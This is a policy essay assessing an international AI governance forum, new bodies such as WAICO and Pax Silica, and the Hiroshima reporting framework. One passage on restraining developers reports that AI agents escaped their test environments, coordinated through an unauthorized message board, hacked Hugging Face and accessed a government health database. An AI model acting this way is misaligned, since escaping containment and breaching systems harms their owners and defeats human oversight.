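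The internet is also partly centralized, since a nonprofit corporation, ICANN, manages its system of domain names and numbers. Kerry took part in ICANN's move away from US government control, first as an official and later as a lawyer at a firm that advised on the new structure. He and his colleagues see ICANN as proof that governments, companies and users can run something together for a long time. ICANN is also an example of a single body doing a narrow job that everybody depends on.

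They also caution that AI raises much broader public policy questions than moving data between computers does, so governments need a larger role. They note that networks also spread harmful information on the internet, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

A more basic difficulty with the internet analogy is that spare routes make traffic hard to stop. This helps information spread but is unhelpful when the aim is to stop a dangerous model. A developer facing strict rules in one country can similarly look for a country with looser ones. Kerry and colleagues warn that companies may exploit differences between national rules, but the analogy contains no remedy for this.

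### Three new institutions and the July 2026 session

Events in 2026 partly tested both positions. On July 23 the forum discussed three new arrangements, one universal and two led by rival powers.

| | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | UN General Assembly | China | US State Department |
| Start | First session in Geneva, July 6–7, 2026 | Founding agreement in Shanghai, July 16, 2026 | First summit in December 2025, second in June 2026 |
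| Members | All 193 UN member states | 29 founding countries | 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 |
| Main purpose | Exchange between governments, companies, scientists and civil society | International cooperation on AI development and governance | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
| Form | Forum that does not negotiate | Intergovernmental organization | Partnership based on a nonbinding declaration |

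The remarks in the published summary are anonymous and come from a selected group. China is not one of the forum's governments, so the remarks about WAICO are probably mostly the views of outsiders. They were also made only a week after WAICO was founded.

### Speed and legitimacy

Organizers of the Global Dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Several participants at the July session were cautiously positive about the meeting, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

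Its future is uncertain. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has three years. Oweke explains that the results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028, when governments could open talks on a legal instrument or end the UN's AI work. Treaty talks would therefore begin, at the earliest, almost five years after ChatGPT's release.

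In the submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This supports the forum leaders' view of what members want from the UN. But if the UN works only on access, countries without a seat in other institutions will have little say over the safety of the systems they import.

Kerry answers the complaint about the 118 countries by arguing that the countries where AI has advanced most face the greatest need to act. Kerry also names 19 countries of the Global South that take part in the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Hiroshima supporters' group or the 2023 safety summit. Only three of them (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) are in sub-Saharan Africa. A country that joins the Hiroshima group endorses a code that others wrote, which is a weaker form of participation than drafting it.

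### Experiment or waste

Kerry and colleagues accept that networks duplicate work, but they see the overlap as a set of natural experiments in which some initiatives do better than expected and others fail. Governments can learn from these experiments only if somebody compares the results, and no one in a network has a duty to do so. Still, the merger of the Global Partnership's work with the OECD's suggests that members can correct an overlap once it becomes obvious.

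Scientific reports are a harder case. The UK convened a panel that produces the International AI Safety Report, and the UN now has its own panel of 40 experts. Participants in July saw the two converging on risks such as labor disruption and biological weapons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first panel and co-chairs the second, so their agreement is a weaker argument for having two panels than it would be if they were fully separate.

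With incident reporting, duplication looks more like waste. If one country counts near misses and another counts only actual harm, nobody can add up or compare their figures. Participants warned about such differences and noted that New York and California have coordinated on defining an AI incident. At a UN Security Council meeting on September 23, Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Several bodies could still collect the reports if they used the same definition.

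Attending meetings also costs money. In about six weeks in summer 2026, officials could have gone to the G7 summit, the Global Dialogue, two other UN gatherings in Geneva and China's AI conference in Shanghai. A large foreign ministry can send people to all of them, but a small one may miss most, even where membership is open. The mapping tools from the forum's spring session would help a small ministry choose which meetings to attend, but would not cover its travel costs.

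### Restraining a dangerous developer

In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government health statistics database. OpenAI and the database were in different countries, both of which take part in the forum.

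Voluntary cooperation gives Australia little to enforce in such a case. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The EU has binding rules, though in 2026 it postponed those for high-risk uses by 16 months. In September 2026, Guterres argued that pauses by individual developers would not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and uneven, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

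A central agency would face a different obstacle, because for now it would need the consent of a US government that rejects the idea of a global regulator. At the Security Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the UN panel's first report, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agency without the US would not cover three-quarters of that computing power, whereas an agreement between the US and China alone could cover about 90%.

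National governments can restrain developers when they want to. The July participants discussed a US government hold on the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The hold led many Pax Silica members to seek reassurance about their access to American models, so allies may see such safety measures as a threat to their supply.

Some of the proposals at the Security Council went further than voluntary codes but did not call for a global regulator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate models and verify compliance. Altman, who had wanted an IAEA for AI in 2023, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. The forum leaders' network could accommodate much of this, since they already want national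 safety institutes to recognize each other's work. Verification would still require legal access to the laboratories. Participants in July complained that outsiders see little of how the laboratories manage risk beyond what the companies publish, and generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed in addition to the institutes.

### Cooperation with China

In 2025 Kerry and colleagues expected the deepest cooperation among allies and only limited cooperation with China in bodies such as the UN. China had joined the declaration at the UK's safety summit in November 2023 but not the one in Seoul in May 2024. Kerry and colleagues made an exception for military AI, where they thought no wider consensus was possible until the US and China agreed.

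China has since founded its own organization, WAICO. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Guterres, who attended the launch, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is set up as a central body, but with 29 members it is so far one more institution in the network. Speakers at the July session noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more for show than a commitment. One suggestion was that China helps other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

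Pax Silica has the qualities that the forum leaders admire in small groups. It is flexible, and it added ten partners at its June summit alone. However, it focuses on supply chains and growth. At that summit Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, urged governments to approach AI through opportunity rather than restriction, as IANS reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Small groups that move fast will not necessarily work on the risks that worry everyone else. Several July participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. In November the US and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, with five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

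Participants also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage governments to think in terms of two camps. Kazakhstan has joined both, so membership in one does not yet rule out the other.

They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the US and China first cooperated on specific issues. Of the 194 speeches there, 128 mentioned AI, up from only five speeches four years earlier. But the concrete result came from a separate summit in Washington, where Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

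Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

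These agreements are about as narrow as Kerry and colleagues predicted. They also fit neither plan very well, since two rivals made them outside the UN and any group of allies. The incident channel is bilateral, so a country like Australia would have to learn about the next breach some other way.

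## What the forum has influenced

Several policies the forum recommended in 2021 now exist. This alone is weak evidence of influence, because people who meet officials several times a year tend to recommend what officials are already considering. A fair test is whether the policy came about, whether the forum proposed it before governments had started on it, and whether any official text or participant attributes it to the forum.

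It is hardest to establish whether the forum deserves credit for a policy change. Under the Chatham House rule, a participant who saw an official change position in a meeting could not name the official. The official would probably use the new argument in an internal memo without citing the forum. The published record seldom helps. Dialogue 16, in December 2022, reviewed progress on the 2021 recommendations, but Brookings' published entry gives no results.

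The forum also takes in ideas from its participants. Kerry and colleagues write that their proposals for regulatory cooperation came from the dialogues as well as their own research. Some proposals may have started with the same officials who later carried them out, in which case the forum only recorded an existing plan. The forum's influence could also be underestimated, because an official who already favored a policy may have used the dialogues to win over other governments, and nothing public would show it.

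### Six recommendations from 2021

| Recommendation | What happened | Who was already moving by October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of AI (R3) | The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU AI Act of 2024 uses similar wording | The OECD, since 2019; the US, in a law from January 2021 |
| Risk-based approach (R4) | US-EU roadmap on AI risk in December 2022; NIST framework in January 2023; no shared risk classes | The EU, in its draft law; the US Congress, which had told NIST to write the framework |
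| Redlines (R5) | EU bans apply from February 2025; no list shared by all seven governments | The EU, in its draft law |
| Sandboxes (R7) | EU law requires them in every member state; no joint platform of the seven | The EU, in its draft law; several financial regulators |
| Trade rules (R13) | AI clauses in some bilateral deals; the WTO rule still covers only goods | Australia and Singapore, whose digital trade deal took effect in December 2020 |
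| Joint projects (R15) | US-UK prizes for PETs in 2022 and 2023; US-EU research arrangement in January 2023 that includes climate | Separate national and European programs |

Of the forum's recommendations, a common definition of AI has the clearest outcome, but the timing is weak evidence of the forum's influence. The OECD's 2019 principles already defined AI without naming any technique, and Congress copied that definition almost word for word into US law. The EU was the outlier because its April 2021 draft defined AI by a list of techniques. The final law dropped the list and closely follows the OECD's revised text. Kerry and colleagues had argued for this kind of definition, but they also called convergence on one "already partly underway". Most EU countries belong to the OECD, which gave the wording a more direct route into EU law than the forum did.

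Governments had also acted on risk before the forum did. In September 2021, a month before the forum's report, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of cabinet-level officials, declared that AI rules should be proportionate to risk. The council's roadmap and NIST's framework grew out of work that had already begun. Tabassi led the framework at NIST before joining Brookings, so in this case expertise moved from government to the forum. The more specific ideas, shared risk classes or at least a register of each country's classes, have not been put into practice.

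The EU banned social scoring, which the forum had suggested as a first entry for a common list of redlines. The closest thing to a worldwide redline is a sentence in UNESCO's November 2021 recommendation that advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and negotiators had largely settled its text before the forum's report came out.

The sandbox platform is perhaps the most revealing failure. Its first stage, a shared record of trials, required little more than a website and staff to maintain it. The EU's law provides for a single website with information on the EU's own sandboxes, but nothing similar has appeared for the seven governments. It would have been an easy place to start if they had treated the forum's recommendations as a work program.

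Trade policy has moved slowly in the direction the forum wanted. The UK and Singapore, for instance, included AI in a digital economy agreement that took effect in 2022. Kerry and colleagues had noted that recent trade deals already covered AI and supported standards for it, so the agreement continued an existing trend. They also wanted a rule for services equivalent to the WTO's rule on technical standards, but there still isn't one.

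The timing of the joint projects is the most consistent with the forum having influenced them. The US and the UK announced their PETs prizes in December 2021, two months after the report but two months before the roundtable at which the forum considered PETs. Officials had probably been preparing the prizes for some time. The US-EU arrangement came almost a year after that roundtable, so the forum could have contributed to it. The arrangement covers extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and agriculture. But climate was an obvious choice anyway, since the EU was already proposing to use AI for its Green Deal. The arrangement is also much more modest than a CERN for AI.

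No known official source credits the forum for any of the six. Brookings describes the 15 recommendations and quotes praise for them on its page about the forum's history, but does not claim that any government changed a policy because of them. The organizers would have good reason to publicize such a change. Confidentiality may partly explain why they have not, but it would not stop them from citing a public document.

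### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is the closest thing to a documented case of the forum's influence. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies applied the G7's code of conduct, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft that summer and launched the framework in February 2025. The first 19 company reports appeared in April, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, or in early May, according to Bogen and colleagues.

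On May 27, 2025, the forum held Dialogue 26 on the framework. Brookings calls the framework "upcoming" in its listing, but companies had already used it by then. The forum had a better chance to influence the design at Dialogue 23 in October 2024, when participants discussed the Hiroshima process after the pilot and four months before the launch. Their comments are not public.

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues published their assessment of the first round. Brookings produced it with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, and not through the forum. The report does not mention the forum or CEPS, although four of its ten authors (Kerry, Meltzer, Tabassi and Tanner) have also worked on the forum. At the launch, Kerry introduced the forum as a project with CEPS and then thanked CDT for its work on the new report (transcript in Brookings,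 *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Any effect of the report is therefore evidence of what the forum's leaders can do, and only indirectly of what the dialogues do.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24 company reports filed by late November 2025. Nine of the 24 organizations were Japanese and seven were American, and 18 had at least 250 employees. The researchers also interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 responses to a survey. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the survey does not represent the whole field.

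They found that the framework's flexibility attracted different kinds of organizations but made their reports hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten mixed the two. Many questions covered whether a company did something but not how, so the answers were vague. Companies seldom distinguished current practices from plans or gave figures such as error rates. Some developers of the most advanced models mainly linked to their own policy documents, though they had the most staff to answer the questions and faced the most public scrutiny. A small company with fewer such documents might well give more informative answers.

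The OECD released version 2.0 of the framework on May 28, 2026. Several of its changes match the January recommendations, but companies had asked for some of those changes earlier, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarizes a September 2025 analysis.

| Recommendation of January 2026 | Version 2.0 | Had companies asked for it in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Match questions to an organization's role and size | Mostly adopted: separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and simpler reporting for small firms | Yes, for roles |
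| Mix structured and open questions | Adopted: several questions combine tick boxes with free text | Yes |
| Give clearer guidance, with examples of good answers | Partly: more structure, but no examples among the announced changes | Yes, for guidance |
| Create a separate, lighter framework and keep the main one demanding | Different: the OECD simplified the main framework | They asked for simpler formats |
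| Let readers filter reports by type of organization, size and topic | Partly: readers can browse by keyword, country and period | Not among the main requests |
| State which parts an outsider has audited | Not among the announced changes | Not among the main requests |
| Admit organizations from 13 more countries that support the process | Not among the announced changes | Not among the main requests |
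| Tie updates to major changes in a system | Not adopted: reports remain annual | Not among the main requests |

The OECD clearly adopted only recommendations that companies had already made. Those that went further, especially on audits and eligibility, mostly had no visible effect. The audit proposal was fairly modest, since companies would only have had to disclose whether anyone had checked their claims. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks that an organization is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true. It can remove an organization from the list if it learns that the information was false.

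The revision was also under way before the January report came out. At the launch event, Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, said her colleagues were already working on a lighter version for small companies and deployers. They also planned to connect the reports to the OECD's database of tools for trustworthy AI, a change that appears in version 2.0 but not in the January recommendations. The closest thing to an official credit came when Plonk thanked Brookings and CDT for their research and said their work helped "get out the word", which mostly credits them with publicity.

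The OECD's explanation of the revision names neither Brookings nor CEPS. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* attributes version 2.0 to stakeholder feedback and a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) also mentions advice from unnamed individual experts, who may have included Brookings scholars. Salesforce says in OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that it contributed.

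The same people often appear at several points in this process. Microsoft's Amanda Craig, for example, recommended the framework in a statement from the OECD (2025), gave Bogen and colleagues feedback on their report, and spoke at its launch. With so few people involved, an idea can reach the OECD through several of them at once. The January report probably reinforced changes that the OECD wanted to make anyway. It might have had more influence if it had come out six months earlier, before the OECD had analyzed the first round itself.

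The revised framework has made comparison easier. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers 31 organizations that reported between June and September 2026. Of these, 26 build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those 26 describe specific ways of identifying the risks. Participation is still modest, given that more than 50 organizations had pledged in May to file a report. The OECD first set a deadline of September 1 for inclusion in its next analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management* gives the deadline as January 15, 2027. The G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the process, so even if the forum clearly influenced the framework, it influenced something its political sponsors had stopped promoting.

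### Praise, access and careers

The best-known official endorsement came from Nadine Dorries, then the UK's secretary of state for digital matters. According to Brookings, she called the 2021 report "excellent" and a "helpful step" toward international cooperation. She was speaking at the forum's launch event for the report, and guests at a launch are usually polite about the publication. Her remarks show that a minister publicly supported the report, but not that it changed British policy.

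The forum's conferences in Brussels are better evidence of its access to officials. Kerry, Meltzer and Renda curated the 2023 International AI Summit, where the speakers included Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, according to Qwoted's *International AI Summit 2023*. The forum helped curate the summit again in December 2025, and Niamh Smyth, an Irish minister of state, took part, according to Forum Europe. Choosing an event's subjects and speakers can affect what officials discuss there, but by the 2023 summit the EU was finishing the AI Act and its main structure was already in place.

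People have moved between official bodies and the forum's circle, most clearly into the forum. Kerry came from the US Commerce Department and Tabassi from NIST. Andrew Wyckoff, who joined the forum's leaders in writing the case for a network, had run the OECD directorate responsible for its AI principles. Renda had been on the European Commission's expert group on AI before the forum existed. Their knowledge and contacts make the forum's influence more plausible, but they could have used both without the forum. Meltzer moved to industry, and by January 2026 was working on global AI policy at Amazon Web Services, according to Bogen and colleagues.

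No independent assessment of the forum's influence seems to exist. Most public comment on its value comes from its hosts or guests at their events. A serious evaluation would need early drafts of the policies the forum may have influenced and interviews with officials from the seven governments, including some who stopped attending.

### The US and the EU in late 2026

The forum has not brought the US and the EU close to a common approach to regulation. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, but the act's transparency rules already apply. The US federal government has no equivalent of either set of rules, only a June 2026 executive order under which developers may volunteer early access to their models.

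The order also weakens NIST, the American institution that did most to build a shared method. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and leaves NIST with only a consultative role. The order does not mention testing, and the purpose of the early access, beyond deciding whether a model falls under the order, is unclear. NIST's center for AI standards has separate agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but it may or may not be allowed to use the new access for those evaluations.

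The EU's delay temporarily narrows the gap, because a company selling a high-risk system in both markets now has fewer European duties. But the forum had recommended agreeing on which systems are risky and what to do about them, and the delay doesn't produce agreement on either. The gap will widen again in December 2027 unless the EU changes the law or the US adopts its own rules. New US rules seem unlikely under President Donald Trump, who told foreign leaders in November that the US opposes robust regulation of AI.

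The two sides have found it easier to cooperate on supply chains. The EU and Germany joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership in June 2026. Some participants in the forum's July session welcomed the approval of the first European technical standard supporting the AI Act. The standard could eventually help American companies that sell in Europe comply with EU law, though this is a rather one-sided form of alignment.

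The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80% of the framework's questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those questions (about 46% of the total) align strongly or partly with the rules. A company that has prepared its documents for the EU can therefore reuse many of them in a Hiroshima report. A Hiroshima report is less useful for meeting the EU rules, since the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.
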